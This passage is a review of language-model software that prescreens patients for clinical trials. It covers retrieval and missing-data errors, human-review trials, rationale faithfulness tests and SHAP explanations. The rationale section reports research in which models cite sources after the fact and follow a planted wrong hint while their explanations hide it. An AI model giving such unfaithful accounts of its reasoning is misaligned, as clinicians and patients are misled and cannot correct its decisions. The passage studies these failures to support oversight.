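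Morrison, Sushil and Young (2025), in *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models*, warn that retrieval can lose the order of events. In the blood thinner example, a February note that names the drug matches the criterion closely, but a March note of a phone call, in which a nurse told the man to stop "the new tablets", matches it poorly. The model may receive only the February note, in which case the man is wrongly excluded even though the model's conclusion is sensible given that note.

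His own doctor could spot this at once, and so could a coordinator who opened the chart. They need the passage behind the judgment, its date, and a list of the documents that the software searched. The passage alone can mislead them because it is a genuine quotation, and nothing in it shows that a later note contradicts it. The list matters because some systems read only part of the record. *Translating evidence into practice* describes a version of TrialGPT that a hospital in San Antonio adapted for its own use. This version reads each progress note in full but no other documents, so a fact that appears only in a laboratory report cannot affect the result.

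Patient-centred systems may also have to retrieve trials before assessing them. When a centre's list exceeds 1,500 trials, TrialGPT 2.0 makes a shortlist and assesses only the trials on it. A suitable trial left off the shortlist gets no score or reasons.

### Judging each criterion

Some criteria, such as age, require only comparing numbers. Others require the software to recognise synonyms, understand negation ("no history of diabetes") or infer something that no doctor wrote down. Kern found that TrialTriage disagreed with the expected answer in more than half of one batch of synthetic cases. The system recognised "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer", although the two were equivalent under the trial's rules. Kern noticed the fault because every synthetic case came with an answer key. Hospitals have no such key, so a fault like this could cause the system to reject patients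 for months.

In San Antonio, the software accepted two patients with Lewy body disease for a trial on psychosis related to Alzheimer's disease, and another patient whose recent heart trouble should have ruled them out for safety reasons. A coordinator can catch such mistakes because the patients are on her list, but she needs to see the criterion and the supporting passage side by side.

CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* describes an analysis of matching errors in which missing structured data accounted for 28% of the errors and often led the software to reject patients whose notes implied a fact without stating it. Ambiguous wording and negation accounted for another 18%. Every system therefore needs a missing-information policy, a rule for deciding a criterion when the record lacks the relevant information. Treating missing information as a failure removes patients from the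 list, while treating it as a pass gives the coordinator more charts to check.

When a patient's record lacks a fact that formal screening could supply, TrialGPT 2.0 lowers its confidence estimate but not necessarily its score, while TrialTriage labels the case "ambiguous". The handling of missing information affects many people, since Kern cites studies in which 20% to 25% of prescreened patients had records too incomplete or unclear for a definite label. A coordinator can challenge its effect on a patient only if the output distinguishes "does not meet this criterion" from "not documented". Many systems also give a written reason for each judgment, but a fluent reason may not describe what determined the judgment.

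### Combining the judgments

Ghosh and colleagues set out the standard way to turn these judgments into a label. Here $C_{exc}$ is the set of exclusion criteria, $C_{inc}$ is the set of inclusion criteria, and the first line that applies decides the case:

$$\text{label} = \begin{cases} \text{ineligible} & \text{if the patient meets any } c \in C_{exc} \\ \text{irrelevant} & \text{if the patient fails any } c \in C_{inc} \\ \text{eligible} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

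This rule makes wrongful rejection much more likely than wrongful acceptance. Suppose software judges each of 60 criteria independently and is correct 99% of the time. A patient who meets every criterion is accepted only if all 60 judgments are correct, which has a probability of $0.99^{60}$, or about 55%. A patient who fails one criterion is accepted only if the software misjudges that criterion and judges the other 59 correctly, which happens less than 1% of the time.

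Real systems do better than this because prescreening covers fewer criteria and mistakes tend to cluster in the same difficult records. But the effect is visible in RECTIFIER's earlier accuracy test. The tool was right at least 97.9% of the time on each of 13 criteria, according to *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*, but Ghosh and colleagues give its overall accuracy as 92.7%. That was still higher than the 89.1% that trained staff achieved.

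Morrison and colleagues note that requiring a perfect match often excludes patients who might qualify in practice, and that one group got better results by giving important criteria more weight. The coordinator benefits most from seeing which criterion decided the case. If a patient passed every criterion but one, the failed criterion is the pivotal condition, the fact whose change would reverse the decision, and she can check it in a minute or two. A patient who failed six criteria is a much less promising candidate for a second look.

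### Ranking and human review

TrialGPT 2.0 gives each trial a fit score from 0 to 100. Scores above 90 mean "Highly Recommended", scores from 80 to 90 mean "Possible Match", and anything lower is "Low Fit". A good trial with a score of 79 is therefore put in the same category as a clearly unsuitable one. The clinician who reviews the list could notice this if she sees the score as well as the category and looks past the first few results, but her own filters can also hide trials.

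Reviewers then make their own mistakes when they accept a wrong match or dismiss a correct one. The French interviewees welcomed automated prescreening, but all wanted people to do the final check. A statistician among them worried that false alerts would lead staff to ignore the tool. A higher cut-off would reduce these alerts but leave more of the suitable patients unreviewed.

A model can rank trial candidates accurately without increasing enrolment. Kern cites a randomized trial of 20,707 patients in which a model ranked candidates well but had no effect on enrolment. Staff rejected 23.2% of its notifications because the model lacked clinical facts central to trial eligibility.

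### Why eligible patients may get no recommendation

To be recommended, a trial must look like a sensible next step for the patient as well as one the patient is eligible for. In a live test at the University of Illinois Cancer Center, TrialGPT 2.0 proposed 339 trials for 27 cases. Clinicians judged the patients eligible for 327 of these but recommended only 45. Fang and colleagues report several reasons. Some patients were too frail for an intensive treatment. In other cases, standard care or a more closely targeted drug looked better, the evidence behind a biomarker was weak, or the doctors had asked for help with a diagnosis rather than a treatment.

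Disputes about eligibility concern the record and the protocol, and a coordinator can often settle them with a dated test result. Contesting a recommendation means arguing about what is good for the patient, so the treating clinician and the patient have to be involved. They also need to see the local matching policy. If a centre has set the software to prefer treatment trials to diagnostic ones, a diagnostic trial will rank low however well the patient fits it, and the objection is then to the policy. TrialGPT 2.0's fit score covers both eligibility and recommendation, so the reader has to check the reasons listed under a low score to see which is in dispute.

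Recommendations also depend on factors unrelated to the patient. La Rosa and colleagues heard that French hospitals lose income when they refer a patient to a trial elsewhere, and that clinicians get no reward for discussing trials. Some clinicians instead put forward patients they expect to fail screening, because they find it hard to refuse them without an objective reason. Patients who hear only about recommended trials have no reason to ask why nobody recommends another trial, as they could if they knew they were eligible for it.

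### Patients who are never flagged

Nobody can contest a "not eligible" label that the software doesn't show to anyone. Some patients have no label at all, because a database query excluded them before the software read any notes.

People who prescreen by hand also overlook patients. "The truth is, we must miss some," an oncologist told La Rosa and colleagues, because nobody can keep every open trial in mind during a consultation. According to *Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening*, 70% of cancer patients who meet a trial's criteria are never offered a place. One French research assistant checks the lists from tumour boards, where specialists discuss cancer cases, for patients the doctors missed. The assistant finds many, and for some trials more than half. When a doctor forgets about a trial, there is no record of the omission, but software can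 record every rejection so that someone can check it later.

The French interviewees proposed manual checks only for patients whom the software selects. A trial team could also check a random sample of the patients it rejects. Suppose the software rejects 2,000 people and is wrong about 20 of them. A random sample of 100 would include one of the 20 on average, and has about a 64% chance of including at least one. If the team finds no errors in the sample, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, or 60 patients (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/*n* for an error-free sample of *n*). Random sampling can therefore estimate how often the software wrongly rejects people, but it identifies very few of those people.

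Reviewers find more wrongly rejected patients for the same effort if they start with those who scored just below the cut-off. In San Antonio, experts reviewed all 149 patients and found that the software had missed two of the 11 who were eligible. Both had scored about 1.7, just under the cut-off of 2, and were among 43 patients who scored between 1 and 2. At the hospital's estimate of 20 minutes per chart, a coordinator could have read those 43 charts in about 14 hours and found both patients. Reading all 137 rejected charts would have taken about 46 hours and found no other eligible patients. This was one small trial, and a patient whose record the software has badly misread may score far below the cut-off, so a team should check some low scores as well.

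Teams should sample each trial separately. *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification* tested the older ChatGPT-4.0 on 124 tumour-board cases. The share of suitable patients the model found ranged from none to all, depending on the trial. An average across trials would have hidden the complete failures. Coordinators can also count how many patients each criterion excluded. If one criterion accounts for most of the exclusions, the software may have misread it.

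When information is missing, the software can request it. TrialTriage emails the investigator, sends a reminder after 24 hours, and runs the classification again when a reply arrives. Kern tested this on six ambiguous cases. Four got a definite label, and two remained ambiguous because the replies contained nothing useful. The new information changes the output but isn't added to the patient's record, so it will still be missing when the next trial searches that record. The emails also don't help patients whom the software has confidently but wrongly rejected.

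### RECTIFIER: more charts in the same time

Evidence from real recruitment is still scarce. Of the 31 studies that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, about half used synthetic or public patient data, and only two used data from ongoing randomized trials. One of those two concerned RECTIFIER, whose randomized comparison with manual prescreening appeared in *JAMA* in February 2025.

Eligible patients made up 20.4% of the 2,242 in the RECTIFIER group and 12.7% of the 2,234 in the manual group. This gap seems to reflect how many charts were reviewed rather than a difference in accuracy. Blood explains that staff spent the same number of hours each week on each group, and reports eligibility rates by sex that are nearly identical in the two groups (for men, 21.4% with RECTIFIER and 21.6% without it). The manual rates are too high to describe everyone in that group, so they presumably describe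 only the patients whose charts staff reviewed. If so, staff working by hand reviewed only about 1,300 of their 2,234 charts, while RECTIFIER covered nearly all the charts in its group.

The benefit was therefore mostly speed. Mass General Brigham quotes the lead author as saying that AI could almost halve the time a trial needs to fill its places. That is consistent with the 35 enrolments in the RECTIFIER group against 19 in the manual group, though the numbers are small. About 7% of the eligible patients in each group enrolled, so the extra patients RECTIFIER found were about as likely to join as the others. Staff could still get to the unread charts of patients missed in the manual group, but nobody had any reason to go back to a chart that RECTIFIER had rejected.

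The study did not test whether anyone corrected wrong outputs. Its main measure was the number of patients found eligible, followed by enrolment. It covered a single trial in one hospital group. According to the ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry, *Manual Versus AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Screening Using Large-Language Models (MAPS-LLM)*, a database query selected the patients before the random assignment. The query required a documented diagnosis of heart failure, a measurement of the heart's pumping function in the past two years, and the ability to speak English or Spanish. Patients the query missed were in neither group, so the comparison cannot show how many there were.

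### Parikh and colleagues: more accurate, no faster

A team led by the oncologist Ravi Parikh studied accuracy more directly in a randomized evaluation published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. Research staff reviewed the past records of cancer patients either alone or with software that had extracted the facts for each criterion. Parikh reports in *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility* that staff were right 71% of the time alone and 76% with the software. The software on its own was less accurate than the staff, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*.

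Staff took about 37 minutes per chart with or without the software. Parikh's explanation is that staff using it spent their time checking its work instead of searching for information. If so, the lack of time savings is partly good news, because it suggests that they really did check.

The averages hide large differences between criteria. With the software, accuracy rose from 81% to 91% for tumour biomarkers but fell for performance status, a doctor's rating of how well a patient copes with daily life. French interviewees had also singled out performance status as a criterion on which doctors often disagree. Where the software was badly wrong, staff who used it did worse than staff who worked alone, which Parikh attributes to automation bias. On other criteria, the software was right but staff distrusted it, and staff using the software did worse than the software alone. Parikh attributes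 this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's existing beliefs.

This evaluation comes closer than the RECTIFIER trial to measuring correction, because it scored the final answers for accuracy, including those where the software had been wrong. But the average for each criterion doesn't show whether a reviewer caught a mistake or ignored the software and happened to be right. Massive Bio's *Joint Human and AI Teams Bring Real-Time Trial Matching* reports that only two coordinators reviewed the 356 charts, so the results may also reflect their personal habits. The work took place at one cancer centre, using lung and colorectal cancer records. The software company Mendel.ai paid for it, although Winship Cancer Institute states that the company had no part in the design or analysis.

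### TrialGPT 2.0: fewer bad suggestions, and some misses

Fang and colleagues tested TrialGPT 2.0 on 288 past cases and then on live ones. For each of 188 past cases, clinicians reviewed up to ten trials that the software had rated "Highly Recommended", and they endorsed at least one in 91% of these cases. They did not review lower-ranked trials, so this figure does not measure how often the software missed suitable ones.

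The other 100 cases came from the National Cancer Institute, where the list had only nine trials and clinicians could review every one. Two clinicians each worked through all 900 pairs of patient and trial, with the software's help for half of the cases and without it for the rest. On average, help cut the time they spent deciding from 129.8 to 58.4 seconds per patient, a reduction of 55.0%. That does not include the time they spent reading about the patient. Fang and colleagues also compared the labels with a consensus among clinicians:

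| | Agreement with consensus | Unsuitable trial labelled "Highly Recommended" | Suitable trial labelled "Low Fit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 89.0% | 8 | 3 |
| Clinicians alone | 94.2% | 14 | 2 |
| Clinicians with software | 94.0% | 1 | 4 |

With the software's help, clinicians almost stopped recommending unsuitable trials, but they did not miss fewer suitable ones. The counts are too small to tell whether they missed more. Formal screening would probably catch an unsuitable recommendation later, but a suitable trial that a clinician dismissed may never be considered again.

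These figures also give a rough measure of how often clinicians corrected the software. It was wrong about 99 of the 900 pairs, and clinicians who used it were wrong about 54, so they must have corrected at least 45 of its mistakes. But clinicians without it were wrong about only 52. The software made clinicians faster but not more accurate overall. The comparison probably overstates both groups' accuracy, because their own labels helped to form the consensus.

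In the live test, a tumour board at the University of Illinois reviewed 27 cases between February and July 2026. Clinicians searched for trials in their usual way while TrialGPT 2.0 searched separately, and the board then made 54 recommendations from the two lists. The software alone had found 37 of them (69%), the clinicians alone had found nine, and both had found the other eight. For ten patients, the software found a trial that the board recommended when the usual search had found none.

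The live test measured how many useful suggestions the software added, but not how well anyone corrected it. Fang and colleagues did not track whether the patients heard about the trials, joined them or benefited. The test also covered only one board and a small number of patients.

Because the two searches ran side by side, though, the test revealed some of the software's misses. In three cases, every recommendation came from the clinicians. The software had excluded one patient from a trial for people who had not yet had treatment, because the record showed earlier chemotherapy. The clinicians realised that doctors had given the chemotherapy after mistaking the lung tumour for the spread of another cancer, so the tumour had never had effective treatment. In the second case, the protocol excluded patients who had received any other treatment after a particular drug, as this patient had.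 The software applied the rule as written, but the clinicians thought the trial was still worth discussing. In the third, the software ranked relevant trials low because the patient was frail and had advanced dementia, but the clinicians kept them as options.

A hospital that dropped its usual search to save time would no longer find out about cases like these.

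## Testing the written reasons that language models give

Prescreening software built on a language model usually gives a reason with each label, for example "not eligible: eGFR of 28 is below the minimum of 30". A coordinator uses the reason to decide what to check. But if the label depended on something else, the coordinator can correct the kidney result, run the software again and get the same label.

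This can happen because a language model writes a rationale the same way it writes everything else, by producing words that fit the text so far. After "not eligible", a sensible medical reason fits well whether or not it influenced the decision. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts that such text is useful for suggesting a possible reason, but argues that its plausibility is not evidence of what produced the decision. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a rationale can be complete and medically correct without having caused the answer. So even an expert cannot establish faithfulness by reading a rationale. To test this, as with other explanations, someone has to change the supposed reason and run the model again.

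### What a citation can prove

Many systems cite a passage from the record to support their reasons. A reader can check whether the passage exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the system based its decision on that claim.

The existence of a quoted passage is the easiest property to check, because a program can search the record for the words. But a real source may not support the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health advice from chatbots, describes a project called SourceCheckup that found statements with working links to pages that did not fully support them. The same problem occurs in trial matching. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) includes a case in which software rejected a ten-year-old boy from a sleep apnoea trial and gave his age as the reason. His record does give his age as ten, but the trial's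 criteria set no minimum age.

Software still struggles to find the right supporting passage. ArchEHR-QA 2026 was a competition to answer patients' questions from hospital notes. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Arvan, Haeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that came third at picking out the sentences an answer needs. It found 67% of the essential sentences, and 59% of the sentences it picked were essential. When it only had to link a clinician's written answer to the notes, it found 76% of the correct links, and 84% of the links it made were correct. For the harder task, the software drafts several answers and then looks for the sentences those drafts depend on, because that is easier than judging relevance without a draft. This is a reasonable way to find support for an answer, but it cannot show what led the model to write those drafts.

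*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "post-rationalization" for answering first and attaching a suitable source afterwards. In its experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a small open model with general-knowledge questions. When asked who played the Joker in a Batman film, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied four words of the model's answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

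The planted words moved between 9% and 15% of the citations tested on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3% on a fourth set based on web pages. Extra training that rewarded correct answers did not make the citations more faithful. Clinical software may do better or worse than this small model, but a coordinator who shows that a cited passage is out of date may not overturn the label by doing so.

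### Removing the stated reason

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three 2025 models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to give its reasoning in up to five steps and support each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out the text quoted for one step at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

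This does not prove that the other 90% of the steps were made up. An exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model could use all of them and still reach the same answer when one is gone. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower limit on how much the steps matter.

In their other main test, which is harder to explain away, they added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by at least 65 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases. The other two models' explanations almost never did, so a reader would have seen a medical argument for a wrong answer and no sign of what had caused it. An old remark in a patient's notes, such as "not a trial candidate", could conceivably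 affect a prescreening label in the same way.

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models, most of them small or specialised, on 150 exam questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers then removed those concepts from the question one at a time. Removing a concept changed the answer in 23.3% of cases overall, 21.2% when the original answer was right and 39.8% when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and add plausible reasons afterwards.

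Chance may also explain part of the score, which counts every change of answer, including those that would have happened if nobody had removed anything. Answers that varied more from run to run also got higher scores, as expected if some changes were due to chance. In the worked example, about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, one concept that counts as a cause is DiGeorge syndrome, the model's own diagnosis. The printed case never mentions it, so it is unclear what the researchers removed. Khan and Bhuyan recommend that anyone who edits an input and counts changed outputs should also report how often the output changes without the edit. That control would show how much of the 23.3% reflects the concepts themselves.

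Trial eligibility suits this kind of test better than exam questions do, because a patient has to meet every criterion of a trial, whereas any one of several clues can be enough for a diagnosis. If software rejects a patient for one stated reason, and that really is the only obstacle, removing it must make her eligible.

### Asking a model what would change its answer

A coordinator could also ask the model directly what would have to be different for its answer to change. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven models on simple prediction tasks. In one task, the models predicted heart disease from a person's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. The researchers collected each model's predictions for all 1,936 combinations of these values, so they knew exactly which changes would reverse a given prediction.

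When asked for a change that would reverse the prediction, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. On average, OpenAI's o3 overshot by half the full range of the data. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually suggested one too small to reverse the prediction. They found the true smallest change in only 10% to 19% of the heart disease cases, and the more capable models were not clearly better at it.

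Either mistake could mislead a doctor. An overly large change makes a patient who narrowly missed a limit seem far from meeting it. A change that is too small could lead the doctor to order a repeat test that cannot alter the outcome.

### When the record lacks the answer

Rationales are least reliable when the record contains no evidence either way, because the model can fill in the missing information without mentioning it. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested two models that had the explicit option of answering that the record held too little information. Qwen Flash is a language model, while JEV chooses among fixed answers and gives their probabilities but writes no reasons. On questions about one collection of hospital notes, information was missing in 142 cases, of which JEV recognised 56.3% and Qwen 9.9%. On two other collections,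 the models' overall scores were close when they answered all of a patient's questions together.

The collections also follow different rules for handling missing information. One lets annotators infer from the context that a patient does not have an unmentioned condition, while the others set defaults for particular questions. The same model answer about the same patient can therefore be right under one rule and wrong under another.

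Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SATIR*, assume that doctors write down whatever is important, so their software treats a missing fact as absent only if it is important. If a record mentions only "appendicitis", the software still considers the patient for a trial on acute appendicitis, since a doctor might well leave out "acute", but not for one on ruptured appendicitis, because a doctor would almost certainly have recorded a rupture. A language model judges how important each missing fact is, and the software stores the judgment so that an expert can review it.

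### VERDICT: a decision by logic

VERDICT, the system that *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* introduces, builds on SATIR's way of representing trials. It uses language models to read the trial and the record, but a logic program makes the decision. An invented example with three criteria shows how this works. A heart failure trial requires that patients are under 85, have an eGFR of at least 30, and have not taken a certain blood thinner in the past 30 days. A language model turns these criteria into one logical statement, in which ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

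$$\phi = (\text{age} < 85) \land (\text{eGFR} \geq 30) \land \lnot\,\text{thinner}$$

The model then looks for each condition in the record of a 67-year-old woman. Her medication list includes the blood thinner, but the record has no eGFR. VERDICT marks her age and the drug as "observed" and stores the passages that support them. It marks the eGFR as "imputed" if a missing-information policy supplies a value, and as "unresolved" if no policy does.

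Next, a solver checks whether φ can be true given the observed and imputed values. It can assign any value to an unresolved condition, so a missing fact excludes a patient only if a policy turns it into a failure. Here, φ requires that the woman has not taken the drug, and her record shows that she has. No eGFR value could make φ true, so the decision is "ineligible".

A second solver looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. It keeps the trial's rules fixed and gives up as few of the patient's observed and imputed values as it can. The values it has to give up are the pivotal conditions. They depend on the policy for the missing eGFR:

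| Policy for a missing eGFR | Status of the eGFR | Decision | Pivotal conditions | Decision after someone corrects an outdated drug entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume it is below 30 | Imputed | Ineligible | Drug and eGFR | Ineligible |
| Assume it is at least 30 unless the record mentions kidney disease | Imputed | Ineligible | Drug | Eligible |
| Leave it open | Unresolved | Ineligible | Drug | Eligible, with the eGFR still to confirm |

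If the woman stopped the drug months ago, the coordinator can correct the entry and run the solver again. Under the strict policy she stays ineligible because nobody measured her eGFR, but the output lists the missing result, so the coordinator can order the test or object to the policy.

When a patient is eligible, VERDICT looks for the smallest change that would make her ineligible. Failing any one criterion would be enough, and the solver weights all values equally, so in this example it could return her age as the pivotal condition. That answer is correct but doesn't help a coordinator who wants to know what to check before the visit.

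Finally, a language model puts the result into ordinary sentences, but it cannot change the decision. In one printed example, a 65-year-old man became short of breath after a hip replacement, and VERDICT labelled him eligible for a trial on pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). His record confirmed only one important criterion, his age. The rationale stated this and listed 12 items to confirm at the screening visit, including the scan that would show whether he had a clot. Another matcher labelled the same man ineligible because his record contained no such scan. A coordinator could see from the two outputs that the systems treated missing information differently.

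### The pivotal flip rate

If a system names the conditions that decided a case, changing those conditions should change the decision. VERDICT's designers call this property self-faithfulness and measure it with the pivotal flip rate. For each case *j* in a test set $M_\delta$, they note the decision $d_j$, edit the record so that the stated pivotal conditions no longer hold, and run the system again to get a new decision $d'_j$. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the decision changes:

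$$\text{pivotal flip rate} = \frac{1}{|M_\delta|}\sum_{j \in M_\delta} \mathbb{1}[\,d_j \neq d'_j\,]$$

VERDICT scores 100% on this measure, but only because its design mathematically guarantees it. If someone changes the pivotal values in the logical representation, the solver must reach the opposite decision. But a coordinator corrects the written record, not the logical representation, and a language model then has to read that record again.

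An appendix gives the results of this more realistic test. One language model rewrote the record of each rejected patient to remove the stated reasons, another discarded faulty rewrites, and the matcher read the new record from the beginning. Because the second model could also be wrong, a clinician audited a sample of the rewrites it had accepted, and the designers used the audit to adjust the rates:

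| Matcher | Flip rate | Adjusted flip rate (95% interval) | Rewrites the clinician accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERDICT, end to end | 84.3% | 80.9% (56.0–95.0) | 7 of 15 |
| Step-by-step prompt, GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 72.7% (65.0–82.3) | 15 of 18 |
| Original TrialGPT | 61.1% | 55.3% (41.4–61.4) | 14 of 16 |
| Step-by-step prompt, GPT-5 | 59.5% | 67.3% (56.3–83.7) | 13 of 17 |
| LLMMatch, asked to list the changes needed | 57.7% | 55.8% (44.1–66.9) | 14 of 16 |
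| LLMMatch | 48.9% | 51.4% (39.8–67.9) | 14 of 18 |
| ZSPM | 26.6% | 24.1% (17.4–29.7) | 16 of 18 |

LLMMatch is the designers' own single-prompt matcher, and ZSPM is an earlier system from another group. All the matchers except the one labelled GPT-5 ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The language-model matchers changed their decisions in 26.6% to 65.0% of cases, so a coordinator who removed the stated obstacle would often find the patient still rejected. Asking LLMMatch to list the necessary changes raised its rate by only about nine percentage points, which fits what Mayne and colleagues found.

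ZSPM's very low rate may be partly due to the test's design. The designers counted only obstacles that the record positively supported, but ZSPM also rejects patients because information is missing. In those cases, the rewrite would have left the real obstacle in place.

VERDICT's own result is less reliable than it looks. The clinician accepted about 80% of the audited rewrites across all the systems but fewer than half of VERDICT's. Some of the rejected rewrites had not removed the stated obstacle, and others left a record that made no clinical sense. The adjustment for VERDICT therefore uses seven valid cases, so its interval is wide. That interval overlaps with the one for the best step-by-step prompt, and the adjustment shrinks the gap between the two scores from 19 points to 8. The automatic check had also discarded a third of VERDICT's rewrites before the audit, compared with 5% of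 LLMMatch's. If the discarded cases were harder, even 84.3% is too high.

The designers attribute VERDICT's failures mainly to bad rewrites and misreadings of the new record, not to the solver. That is plausible, but in either case the coordinator's correction has no effect. Her advantage with VERDICT is that she can inspect the conditions and values the solver received and find the wrong one. The test covered only changes from ineligible to eligible, so nobody has measured how reliably VERDICT withdraws an "eligible" label when a pivotal fact changes.

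### Following a policy, and choosing one

The designers also tested whether matchers apply a stated policy on missing information. Given only the record and the criteria, LLMMatch and ZSPM reached the decision the policy required in 63% to 70% of cases. Adding the policy to the prompt made little difference. With the most help, other software first applied the policy to each missing item, so the matcher mainly had to combine the results, but it still reached the required decision in only 71% to 81% of cases. Two patients with the same facts could get different labels, and a coordinator who objected that the software had broken the trial's rule would often be right. VERDICT's solver always applies the policy in the same way if the earlier steps identified the conditions correctly.

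Consistency does not make the policy a good one. On 363 patient-trial pairs from a public benchmark, VERDICT running on GPT-5-mini disagreed with the official labels 59 times, and its designers traced every case by hand:

| Source of the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| The policy filled in missing evidence differently from the benchmark | 31 |
| The benchmark's labels were looser than strict eligibility | 14 |
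| A language model misread a criterion | 10 |
| The criterion was one that no patient record could settle | 3 |
| The trial's inclusion criteria were missing from the input | 1 |

In the 31 cases of missing evidence, VERDICT had interpreted the criteria correctly. The benchmark does not specify how to treat missing facts, so these cases reflect a difference in policy more than a misinterpretation. A trial team with a different policy would count a different number of the same software's outputs as errors.

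The 10 misreadings are ordinary mistakes. In a separate audit of 348 criteria from 40 trials, an AI judge rated 94.3% as fully correct after translation into logic. Typical faults were a lost negation or a wrongly grouped exception. In at least four trials, the software also dropped one limit of a range, turning "aged 18 to 65" into "at least 18". If errors were independent, a trial with nine criteria, the benchmark's median, would have about a 41% chance of at least one faulty translation, though most such faults never change a decision.

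In the paper's appendix on risks, the designers call the missing-information policy a value judgment. A strict policy most disadvantages patients who change doctors often, speak another language or lack good insurance, because their records tend to contain less information. The designers could not measure the effect on different groups because the patients in both benchmarks are invented. The invented records are also short and consistent, with a median length of 440 characters in one benchmark. Real records run to many pages and contain contradictions, so VERDICT's accuracy on them is unknown.

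Some evidence suggests that people find VERDICT's rationales useful. A clinician who did not know which system had written each rationale preferred VERDICT's to ZSPM's for 13 of 16 patient-trial pairs, with three ties. On another 16 pairs, the clinician preferred VERDICT's to LLMMatch's in 11 cases and LLMMatch's in three, with two ties. This is one person's opinion, and the clinicians who reviewed material for the study were also its co-authors. A preference for a rationale is also not evidence that the rationale is faithful.

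The designers warn that a rationale backed by formal logic may get too little scrutiny. The proof covers only the step from the encoded facts to the decision, and a reviewer impressed by it may not check whether the facts are right. They recommend displaying the extracted evidence at least as prominently as the solver's result. They also point out that pivotal conditions show staff exactly which entry in a record would have to change for a patient to qualify. A coordinator can use that to find a typing error, but someone under pressure to fill a trial could use it to change a correct entry. The designers therefore want hospitals to log and review every change made to an entry after VERDICT has identified it as pivotal.

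## Explaining a risk score

Software can show which criterion decided a trial label because the criteria are separate. A deterioration score combines many readings into one number, so a nurse who doubts it needs to know how much each reading mattered. For a complex model, developers usually add a second program that estimates this by running the finished model on altered copies of the patient's data. They can instead build a model that people can read directly, which doesn't need a second program.

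Suppose that a ward's software predicts deterioration from age and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. It sends an alert when the risk exceeds 30%. A 71-year-old man with a recorded lactate of 4.8 gets a risk of 45%. Four common methods would explain his alert in different ways:

| Method | What the nurse might see |
|---|---|
| Shapley values (SHAP) | Average patient 10%, lactate +25 points, age +10 points |
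| LIME | Near this patient, each extra unit of lactate adds about 8 points |
| Counterfactual explanation | With a lactate of 2.9, there would have been no alert |
| Anchor | Among similar patients over 65 with a lactate above 4, 97% get an alert |

All four statements could be true of the same model. They answer different questions, and each gives the nurse something different to challenge.

### Shapley values

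Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use them to divide a prediction among a model's inputs, and call the result SHAP. Let $v(S)$ be the average prediction when the software knows only the inputs in the set *S*. If *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

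$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in the prediction when the software receives input *i* after the inputs in *S*. The fraction gives equal weight to every possible order of receiving the inputs.

With two inputs there are only two orders. In the example, the prediction is 0.10 when the software knows neither input, 0.30 when it knows only the lactate, 0.15 when it knows only the age, and 0.45 when it knows both:

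$$\phi_{\text{lactate}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.30-0.10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.45-0.15) = 0.25$$

$$\phi_{\text{age}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.15-0.10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.45-0.30) = 0.10$$

The two shares and the baseline of 0.10 add up to the prediction of 0.45. Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only additive way to assign shares that has this property and two others: a missing input gets no credit, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

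The shares can still mislead the nurse. Lactate alone adds 20 points and age alone adds 5, but together they add 35. SHAP splits the extra 10 points equally, and the screen does not show that the two inputs reinforce each other. The shares also do not show whether an input causes the risk. A high lactate may only be a sign of the infection that is making the man worse, and lowering it would not necessarily make him safer.

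The shares give the nurse a reason to check the lactate first, but she cannot tell from them whether the value is right. If somebody typed 4.8 instead of 1.8, the software still divides the wrong prediction into shares. To find the corrected risk, she has to correct the entry and run the model again, because subtracting the lactate's share may give the wrong answer. Taking 25 points from 45% leaves 20%, but the model predicts 15% without the lactate, and its prediction with a lactate of 1.8 may differ from both.

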